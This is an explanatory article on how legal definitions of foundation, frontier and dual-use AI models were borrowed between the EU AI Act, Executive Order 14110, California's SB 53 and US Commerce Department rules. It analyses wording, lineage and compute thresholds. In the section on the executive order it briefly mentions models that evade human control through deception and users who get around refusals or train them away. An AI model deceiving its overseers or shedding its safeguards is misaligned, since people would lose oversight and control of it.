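# How legal definitions of foundation and frontier AI models were copied between jurisdictions

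## What a legal definition of a model does, and how copying is traced

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, which powered OpenAI's ChatGPT, is one. Since 2023 lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have written rules for the most capable of these models, and each set of rules needs a definition to establish which models it covers. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a 2023 order by President Biden covered "dual-use foundation models", and California and New York regulate "frontier models". The definitions of these terms share a good deal of wording because drafters took phrases from one another or from the same earlier texts.

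The main texts, by date:

- 2021: Researchers at Stanford University coin the term "foundation model".
- June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its amendments to the draft AI Act, including a definition of "foundation model".
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions on AI to US federal agencies. President Trump revokes it on 20 January 2025.
- 13 June 2024: The European Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose AI models apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, the occasion for Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).
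- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier models.
- 18 July 2025: Publication of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission reads the Act.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is Chapter 138 of that year's statutes in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
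- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act. A chapter amendment, meaning a bill agreed at signing that changes the new law soon afterwards, follows in 2026.

### From a definition to a duty

Laws on foundation and frontier models impose duties on companies, but usually identify those companies by the models they have built. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) sets out the four definitions that SB 53 uses to do this. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500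 million. Only large frontier developers face the heaviest duties.

So a start-up that spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a model has only the lighter duties, and a very rich company that stops at 5 × 10^25 is not a frontier developer. The words "or initiated the training of" also cover a developer whose model is unfinished.

Changes to companion terms such as "developer" can alter a law's reach without altering its description of the technology. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and by removing foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. Neither change required redefining "foundation model". The legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic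 risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

The fullest study of how lawmakers reuse such definitions is *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. It advises readers to treat companion terms as part of the definition. In the web edition, Garcia, Tursman and colleagues add that the definitions of these terms "often do the real work of determining who is covered". A legislature that copies another's description of a foundation model but writes its own definition of "developer" will therefore end up with a law that has a different scope.

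European law uses its definition of a model alongside other terms, chiefly "provider" and "placing on the market". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the AI Act may cover models they never release to the public. Whether it does depends both on whether the model meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model and on what the company does with it.

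### Models and systems

A model is the trained component of an AI system, which is the product someone builds around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines a model such as GPT-4 with an interface, safety filters and other software. Recital 97 of the AI Act makes the same distinction, describing models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need further parts such as a user interface.

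It can be hard to decide whether a component belongs to a model or to the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to apply them. When the paper applies this definition to a chatbot, the weights are part of the model, and so is a fine-tuning adapter, which is a small set of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to an existing model. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot) is outside the model, as is a database from which the chatbot retrieves documents. A safety filter might be inside or outside,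 depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own.

This sorting determines which duties a firm has, because the AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of high-risk systems. Training an adapter changes the model, so a firm that does this may become a model provider, while writing a system prompt leaves the model unchanged. A Shanghai court faced a related question in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added drew out the behaviour.

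Companies also use "model" and "system" loosely. For example, OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4. Some statutes mix up the terms too.

### Training compute

Most of these laws also use a number. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, often given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the common type of language model known as a dense transformer, a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

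training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does for each token: about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. The European Commission works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

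6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

That is a little under the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties, is about 130 times higher, and California's threshold of 10^26 is about 1,300 times higher.

Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations. That puts it above the threshold, while the larger model is below it. A law that counts parameters can therefore rank the same two models in the opposite order from a law that counts operations.

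A developer can instead start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second running at half that speed, the Commission calculates about 10^23 operations.

The rule of thumb needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two such models, counts only the active parameters. It estimates that training the larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

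Lawmakers and regulators choose what counts toward the compute total, so a drafter who copies a threshold without its counting rule copies only part of the test. For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data, including data that is later discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate (knowledge distillation). Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

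### Four ways to reuse a definition

Borrowing is the reuse of one legal text's wording in another. A drafter can copy a definition verbatim, but more often adapts it by cutting, adding or swapping words. In 2023, for example, the US standards agency NIST described its definition of an AI system as "adapted from" an international technical standard and a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

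In incorporation by reference, a law says that a term has the meaning given in another law. This leaves no new wording to compare, but the origin is certain. Readers then need to know whether later changes to the original definition carry over. Cavello and colleagues find that US lawmakers most often incorporate the definition of "artificial intelligence" in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019.

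Two texts can also resemble each other because they share a source. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 define an AI system in similar terms, but both draw on the OECD's definition, so the similarity does not show that Colorado's drafters used the European text.

### What counts as evidence of copying

A statement by the drafters is the best evidence of copying, and NIST's note is a good example. But bills seldom name their sources. For SB 53, the handbook says only that one change to the Stanford definition was "likely influenced" by the debates over the AI Act. This is a reasonable inference from resemblance and timing, but the handbook includes no confirmation from the bill's drafters.

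Dates can rule out some copying, because a drafter cannot copy a text that does not yet exist. Successive versions of a bill can also show when a phrase was added and what it replaced. But drafts circulate long before anyone adopts them. When the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, its explanatory memorandum listed alignment with processes then under way in the EU as one of the aims, while the EU's negotiators were moving their text towards the OECD's. Sun and colleagues call this a "bidirectional feedback loop", though the adoption dates alone would suggest that influence ran in only one direction.

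Wording can also be evidence of copying, but shared ideas are weak evidence. Two legislatures regulating the same few models will both mention broad training data and a wide range of tasks, whether or not either has read the other's text. Even a shared number may not identify the source. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared seven papers and policy texts that define foundation, frontier, dual-use or general-purpose models. The figure 10^26 appears in five of them, including two papers from 2023, the year of the Biden order. A later bill with a threshold of 10^26 could have taken it from any of the five.

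Shared oddities are much better evidence of copying. Scholars who work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can independently get a line right but are unlikely to make the same strange error. An odd word choice in a statute is similar evidence if it is rare elsewhere. One candidate is SB 53's "distinctive tasks", where one would expect "distinct tasks", though the phrase also appears in the AI Act's recitals.

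Such comparisons require the exact text of the law, because commentary can misquote it. The handbook's commentary on SB 53 quotes the phrase "designed to produce a generality of outputs", but the wording in the statute, as reprinted at the start of the same entry, is "designed for generality of output".

### Grouping definitions by lineage

Aspen Digital's editors based their main finding, "striking repetition" in definitions across laws with very different goals, on interviews and background conversations with legislative staff and policy drafters. Drafters often reused definitions wholesale, modified them lightly or combined them, with "little visibility into the assumptions carried through from prior contexts". Companion terms that had limited a definition in the original law could be lost in copying. The handbook gives no count of how often this happens, and its editors did not try to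 catalogue every definition, so the finding is better read as informed testimony than as a measurement.

The editors group definitions by lineage, a family of texts that goes back to one progenitor, and print each definition beside an earlier relative to show the changes. They find four families behind almost every legal definition of AI. The first starts from the 2019 defence act, the second from the OECD's recommendation, and the third from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill on automated decisions. The fourth is the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI family, in which the editors place both Executive Order 14110 and SB 53.

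The method is very good for spotting changes, but placing two definitions in the same family does not show that one was copied from the other. The handbook prints the AI Act's final wording as the "lineage definition" beside the executive order's definition, but the Act became law more than seven months after Biden signed the order. Earlier drafts of the Act were already public and could have influenced the order, but its drafters cannot have worked from the final wording. The handbook's entry for SB 53 traces that law's foundation-model definition to the Stanford paper. Tursman, who wrote the handbook's timeline, calls the accompanying chart of influences a "best interpretation".

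Sun and colleagues, who followed the OECD's definitions through successive documents, offer firmer support for the claim that copied definitions lose their original assumptions. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment. By 2024 it had widened the term to cover almost any function that turns inputs into outputs, and it acknowledged that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". It also said it had deliberately kept questions of liability out of what it wrote about AI systems, which was sensible in a non-binding document. The EU then based its definition of an AI system on the OECD's and used it in a law whose purpose is to assign responsibility.

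## The European Parliament's definition of a foundation model, 2021 to 2023

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt, for instance by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. A downstream task is whatever someone later uses the model for, such as sorting customer complaints.

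"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) used the term "foundation model" to name a trend rather than to draw a legal boundary. It noted that the underlying techniques had existed for decades and that recent models differed in their scale and range.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months before the Stanford report, so its draft could not have used the term. That draft regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, which made it a poor fit for a model with no single purpose. The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, adopted its own version on 6 December 2022, according to its negotiating note of 17 October 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. That version added rules for "general purpose AI systems". The Parliament went further in June 2023 and brought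 "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

### From Stanford's wording to the Parliament's

The Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Amendment 168 inserts the definition as Article 3(1c). The official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

| Element | Stanford, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 |
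|---|---|---|
| Thing defined | "any model" | "an AI system model" |
| Data | "trained on broad data" | "trained on broad data at scale" |
| Training method | "generally using self-supervision at scale" | none |
| Design | none | "designed for generality of output" |
| Adaptability | "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned)" | "can be adapted" |
| Range of use | "a wide range of downstream tasks" | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |

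The amendments do not cite Stanford, but there is strong evidence that the Parliament borrowed from its definition. The Parliament used a term that Stanford had coined less than two years before, and defined it with the same phrases in the same order. Recital 60e even keeps the Stanford report's phrase "a wide range of downstream tasks", which the article changed. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, also made the connection when it mentioned "various regulatory proposals based on" the Stanford definition.

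The phrase "at scale" appears to be left over from the Stanford report, where it describes self-supervision. The Parliament's drafters removed self-supervision and attached "at scale" to the data.

Recital 60e suggests that the Parliament dropped self-supervision from the definition to cover models regardless of training method, and it gives "supervised learning or reinforced learning" as examples. The deletion probably changed little about which models qualified, because Stanford had described self-supervision only as the method "generally" used, not as a requirement.

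The phrase "designed for generality of output" matters more because it makes the Parliament's definition depend also on what the developer set out to build. Stanford's definition depends only on how a model was trained and what people can do with it. The Parliament's addition is awkward because a model can do more than its developer planned. The Stanford researchers had remarked that GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks without explicit training for them, and the Parliament made the same observation about foundation models in general in recital 60e. In the next amendment, the Parliament took the opposite approach to generality by defining a "general purpose AI system" as one usable for applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed".

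Recital 60g partly clarifies the boundary by excluding models that are trained for a "more limited set of applications" and cannot be adapted to many other tasks, on the grounds that such models are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. The recital would not exclude a model that a company built only for writing software if others could easily adapt it to legal and medical work. But the company could still argue, with some support from the article's wording, that it had never designed the model for general output.

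"Distinctive" is the strangest change. A distinctive task is one with a characteristic feature, but the intended meaning seems to be tasks that differ from one another, which would be "distinct". This is most likely a slip. The same recitals contain others, including "reinforced learning" for reinforcement learning and, in recital 60h, "fundamental models" for foundation models. "AI system model" is also clumsy, since the Parliament elsewhere treated a system as something that a company builds from a model.

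### Who proposed the wording, and what depended on it

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees agreed their text on 11 May 2023, a month before the vote, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The committees' definition, given in Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, already had every element of the later one, including "distinctive tasks".

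The official amendments do not identify the member or adviser who wrote the definition. The known dates do not support direct involvement by Stanford. In Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, members of the Stanford group recall publishing an assessment of the main developers a day after the Parliament agreed its position, then engaging "extensively" with EU legislators in the following months. By then the Parliament's wording was settled. Its drafters could simply have read the 2021 report.

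Members of the Parliament justified regulating foundation models by citing their growing importance to the products that other companies build on them. Recital 60g adds that those companies have no control over how the underlying model is developed, which creates an imbalance of power. The Parliament wanted to share responsibility more fairly by giving the original developer its own duties, including risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation.

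The Parliament applied the duties to every provider of a foundation model, so the definition determined which firms had them. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the text had no tiers. A small firm with a modest language model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI, with penalties of 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million. Amendment 164 also excluded foundation models from the exemption for open-source components. The Parliament defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", but it gave no figure and did not make compute part of the foundation-model definition.

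Critics doubted that the definition would work in law. *Frontier AI Regulation* tried to make the term "broad data" more precise by asking whether the data covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large web crawl would meet this test, but a collection of weather data would not. The paper found no definition fully satisfying. It concluded that breadth of data and range of tasks might still be too vague for regulation, though it conceded that judges often have to apply vague concepts.

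Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* raised a different objection, that "trained on broad data at scale" focused too narrowly on data. Developers can achieve general output with a small model and a lot of data, or with a bigger model and less data, so Mozilla wanted model size and compute considered as well. This criticism is fair if the definition was meant to identify the most powerful models. It is weaker if the definition was meant to cover every model on which other companies build, which is the aim the Parliament's recitals describe.

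### Why "foundation model" became "general-purpose AI model"

The Parliament and the Council had to agree on a single text, which they negotiated with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The first took place on the day of the Parliament's vote. The Council's note for the fourth, on 24 October, listed foundation models as a subject for political guidance and included possible compromises but no draft wording. Tech Policy Press reported that the negotiators seemed close at that point to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

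France, Germany and Italy objected in November. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, they wanted the law to address general-purpose AI systems and their uses, and to leave the models to a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. On 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) described the negotiations as stalled. The Parliament insisted on requirements for foundation models, and the Commission had proposed two tiers. The Council was divided between the three governments and Spain, which held its presidency and also favoured two tiers.

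The Spanish presidency had set out a compromise on 28 November, in a second note with the same title as October's. In it, the Council of the European Union explained that its own rules applied to general-purpose AI systems, while the Parliament's applied to models not yet built into a system. The presidency merged the two approaches, taking "general-purpose AI" from the Council's text and "model" from the Parliament's. It said that addressing "general purpose AI models" kept the approach "technology-neutral".

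A technology-neutral rule depends on what a product does, so it still applies when engineers change their methods. The term "foundation model" suggests a particular method, in which one developer trains a broad base model and others adapt it. *Recital 97* of the final Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a similar rationale. It calls for a definition based on "key functional characteristics" and, for legal certainty, separate from the definition of an AI system.

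In a paper listed by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared the terms in the three institutions' drafts. They also concluded that a foundation model was best defined by its general-purpose capabilities, measured by standardised evaluations. The negotiators adopted the emphasis on capabilities but left evaluation methods out of the definition.

The presidency gave only the technical reason for the new term, but governments that disliked rules on "foundation models" might also have found it easier to accept because it was built on the Council's own vocabulary. The three governments did not get the substance they wanted, because the duties still applied to models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that the political agreement of 8 December drew on the Parliament's text for its substance and on the Council's for its structure.

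Stanford's researchers kept the term "foundation model" in their own compromise proposal that December and put "high-impact" models in its upper tier. The Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" was already in the presidency's draft of 28 November, so it cannot have come from the December proposal. The presidency's draft also had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the negotiators lowered to 10^25.

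### The two EU definitions compared

The presidency's draft is an intermediate stage between the Parliament's definition and Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reprint in the Aspen handbook's entries on the EU texts.

| Element | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing defined | "an AI system model" | "an AI model" | "an AI model" |
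| Training | required: "broad data at scale" | example: "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | unchanged from the draft |
| Generality | "designed for generality of output" | none | "displays significant generality" |
| Tasks | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" |
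| Integration | none | into "a variety of downstream systems or applications" | unchanged from the draft |
| Form of release | none | "regardless of the way the model is released on the market" | "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" |
| Exclusion | none in the article | research, development and prototyping before release | the same activities, before a model is placed on the market |

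Bommasani and colleagues describe the Parliament's definition and the Act's as similar to each other and close to the 2021 original. The drafters did have a similar kind of model in mind, but the legal tests are different.

The Parliament's definition required training on broad data, whereas the Act gives training only as an example, introduced by "including where", so a model can qualify without it. The example also refers to the amount of data, not its breadth. It restores "self-supervision at scale", which the Parliament had removed, and the Act moves "downstream" from the recitals back to the article. In these two respects the Act is closer to Stanford's wording than the Parliament's text was. The negotiators evidently did more than edit the Parliament's definition, and the restored phrase probably came from the Stanford report or a text derived from it.

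The wording changed from "designed for generality of output" to "displays significant generality", so the test of generality now depends on the model's behaviour rather than the developer's plans. Under the new wording, a company that built a model for one purpose and then found that it could do many things has a much weaker argument that its model falls outside the definition.

The test for tasks also changed, from what a model can be adapted to do, in the Parliament's text, to what it can do competently, in the Act. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was one of Stanford's original examples of a foundation model. Developers fine-tuned it separately for each use, so it fits the Parliament's phrase "can be adapted". It does few tasks well without fine-tuning, so it is a doubtful case under the Act. The largest original version also had only about 340 million parameters, while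 recital 98 of the Act treats at least a billion, together with large-scale self-supervised training, as a sign of significant generality.

The presidency's draft introduced the word "competently", and neither the Act nor the Commission's 2025 guidelines specify how well a model must perform. Adams, who wrote the handbook's entry on the guidelines, adds that the word implies only competent models are risky enough to regulate, whereas humans are often regulated because of incompetence.

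"Distinctive" was corrected to "distinct" after 28 November 2023. The version that Bommasani and colleagues quote has "distinct tasks" but still has the ungrammatical "capable to competently perform", so someone corrected the adjective before the final language edit. Recital 98 still has "distinctive tasks". Since the same law uses both words, apparently to describe the same thing, it would be hard to argue that the change was meant to alter the definition's scope.

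### The status of the Parliament's definition

The EU never enacted Article 3(1c), which was part of the Parliament's negotiating position, and the AI Act that followed does not define "foundation model". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not add a definition. It rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two categories of company size, but did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

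The Parliament's 2023 definition never became law, so no court has had to interpret it and no regulator has had the power to enforce it. The Commission's guidelines interpret the definition that replaced it. The Parliament's recitals 60e to 60h also lapsed. Recitals in an enacted EU law guide courts without binding them, and courts would naturally have looked to recital 60g for the limits of the term "foundation model".

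In SB 53, California's legislature used almost the same words as the European Parliament. A California court could read the Parliament's recitals as background, but it would have no European ruling to follow on whether "designed for generality of output" depends on what the developer intended or on what the model can do.

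## Executive Order 14110's definition and its federal copies, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 four and a half months after the European Parliament adopted its definition of a foundation model. The order's drafters wanted a narrower category than the Parliament's, limited to models that could help someone build a weapon, attack computer networks or lose control of the model itself. The definition is in section 3(k), which appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model with these features:

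- It "is trained on broad data".
- It "generally uses self-supervision".
- It "contains at least tens of billions of parameters".
- It "is applicable across a wide range of contexts".
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The word "generally" means a model could qualify without self-supervision. The parameter count is the only number in the definition, and it is imprecise because "tens of billions" could start at ten billion or at twenty. Gupta and colleagues read it as more than ten billion.

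The last feature is what makes a model "dual-use", an old arms-control term for things with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear technology. The order gives three examples of dangerous performance: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The order introduces these examples with "such as", so a different danger of similar gravity could also qualify a model. *Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, includes a commentary by Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society, who points out that the order left disinformation, discrimination and effects on workers out of this definition and dealt with them elsewhere.

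A model that is harmless on release still qualifies if someone could easily fine-tune it to design pathogens. The order does not specify how easy the modification must be.

The definition ends by specifying that models qualify "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the dangerous uses. A company therefore could not exempt its model by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents. This makes sense if the purpose is to identify models with dangerous abilities, because users sometimes get around refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights can often train the refusals away.

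### The sources of the wording

The first part of the definition probably comes from the Stanford report, directly or through another text. Like the report, it uses "broad data" and puts "generally" before its mention of self-supervision, which the Parliament had deleted. It has none of the Parliament's additions, such as "designed for generality of output" or "distinctive tasks". Although the Aspen handbook groups the order with the AI Act, the wording suggests that the order and the Parliament's text had a common source.

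The order's list of things at risk comes from the USA PATRIOT Act's 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which the order also adopts by reference a few lines earlier. Both texts refer to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" and to combinations of these. This borrowing explains why "national" appears before economic security and public health but not before "security". The PATRIOT Act used the phrase to describe the damage that would follow if vital systems failed, and the order's drafters used it to describe what an AI model might do.

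The three examples closely resemble a list in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers.

| Danger | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | making it easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, plus radiological and nuclear ones |
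| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | "highly persuasive, individually tailored" disinformation | none |

Two drafters worried about advanced AI in 2023 could each have listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they are much less likely to have independently written "through means of deception and obfuscation." The paper appeared before the order but was later revised, so a phrase in the current version may not predate the order. Even so, the order's drafters most likely borrowed the wording from the paper, though both texts could have drawn on an earlier draft or on the same advisers.

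### The 10^26 trigger

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from section 4.2, on reporting, and does not appear in the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k). Many summaries nevertheless describe such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Gupta and colleagues list the figure among the order's defining features for these models.

That section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. The Secretary was to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until then, the order applied the reporting requirements to:

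- any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations";
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second.

A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would reach the 10^26 threshold for general models in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% the same run would take about a month.

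The definition and the trigger could give different answers about the same model. Take a language model with 20 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 operations

If this model were very good at designing pathogens, it would probably be a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k), but its training compute was about 400 times too low to trigger a report. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would trigger the interim reporting requirement even if no one had shown that it was dangerous.

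Separating the two was practical because a company can estimate compute before it starts training but cannot reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* made this argument and suggested, as one option, treating any foundation model above some amount of compute, for example 10^26, as having "the potential to show sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The order used the number for the same purpose, to identify "potential" dual-use models.

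*Frontier AI Regulation* is therefore the best candidate for the source of the 10^26 figure, but not the only one. Gupta and colleagues also found the figure in a 2023 text by Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. The order gives no reason for the number, and Gupta and colleagues call it arbitrary. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is more distinctive than the number. *Frontier AI Regulation* counted only floating-point operations, whereas the order's wording also covers training on whole-number arithmetic. The phrase is thus a better sign than the number alone that a later text borrowed from the order.

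The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was above nearly every model then available. Gupta and colleagues cite estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5, which Google released in 2024. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned that a fixed number would lose its meaning as better algorithms got more capability from the same compute, and proposed that the threshold might fall over time. Biden's order instead left revision to the Commerce Department. State legislators later wrote the interim figure into their definitions of regulated models.

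Section 4.2(c) of the order also used 10^26, in calling for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The interim test covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with the network and speed described above. A foreign developer who spread the same computation over smaller clusters would have been outside the test.

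### The Commerce Department's proposed rules

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

Three days later the department proposed its rule for cloud companies, which copied the order's definition in full, including the sentence on safeguards (Federal Register, 2024). But the proposed reporting duty depended on a wider term, for large AI models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". It covered models that could help with activities such as social engineering, denial-of-service attacks or spreading disinformation, if they met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". The order's three examples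 had not included disinformation.

The proposal would cover models that met technical conditions the department would publish later in interpretive rules. It did not include the 10^26 figure. A cloud company could tell from the proposal what kind of danger concerned the department, but not which training runs it would have to report.

BIS took almost the opposite approach in its proposed reporting rule for developers, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule also copied the order's definition nearly word for word, splitting it into lettered parts, but the definition did not limit who had to report. Anyone in the United States, and any American company, would have had to notify BIS if they were conducting or planning "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The definition mattered only later, when BIS followed up with questions about the company's dual-use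 foundation models.

The proposal's explanatory text describes the trigger more narrowly than the operative text does, as a "dual-use foundation model training run". Under the operative text, a company training a very large weather model would have had to notify BIS even if the model could only forecast weather. BIS did not explain the difference, though it might have decided that a simple number was easier to enforce.

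The proposal also changed several of the order's technical conditions:

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | more than 10^26 operations | unchanged |
| Biological models | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's network speed | over 100 gigabits a second | over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster's location | a single data centre | no condition |
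| Cluster's computing speed | 10^20 operations a second | more than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Multiplication followed by addition | no counting rule | two operations |

Some chips can skip calculations involving zeros, and manufacturers advertise a higher speed on that basis. The phrase "without sparsity" meant that BIS would have ignored the higher figure. Chips also often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step. Without the counting rule, a developer who counted that step as one operation could have reported half as much compute as a competitor who did the same work but counted two.

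BIS added a definition of "training" that expressly included fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. It was less clear whether companies had to add together the compute used in separate stages. The order's threshold applied to the compute used to train a model, while the proposal's applied to the compute used in a "training run", which it defined as "any process" by which a model learns. A company might have argued that its initial training and later fine-tuning were two runs, each below the threshold.

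The definition was written to identify dangerous models, but BIS also used it for a compatible purpose, identifying strategic assets, in a rule concerned as much with supply as with misuse. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about the industries that support national defence. It therefore justified reporting partly by the military's need for these models, and said the information would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of them.

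### NIST, NTIA and Congress

Other agencies used the definition in documents that imposed no duties. Section 4.1 of the order, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), directed NIST to write guidance on secure software development for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, and guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use models. In July 2024, NIST published the software guidance and a draft on managing misuse risk, both of which relied on the order's term. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, which fits the definition's examples about weapons and cyberattacks better than its example about a model evading human control.

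The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, published a report the same month that kept the order's category of dual-use foundation models but added the condition that their weights be widely available. The safeguards rule is especially important for these models because developers cannot stop people from altering downloaded copies. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights at that time.

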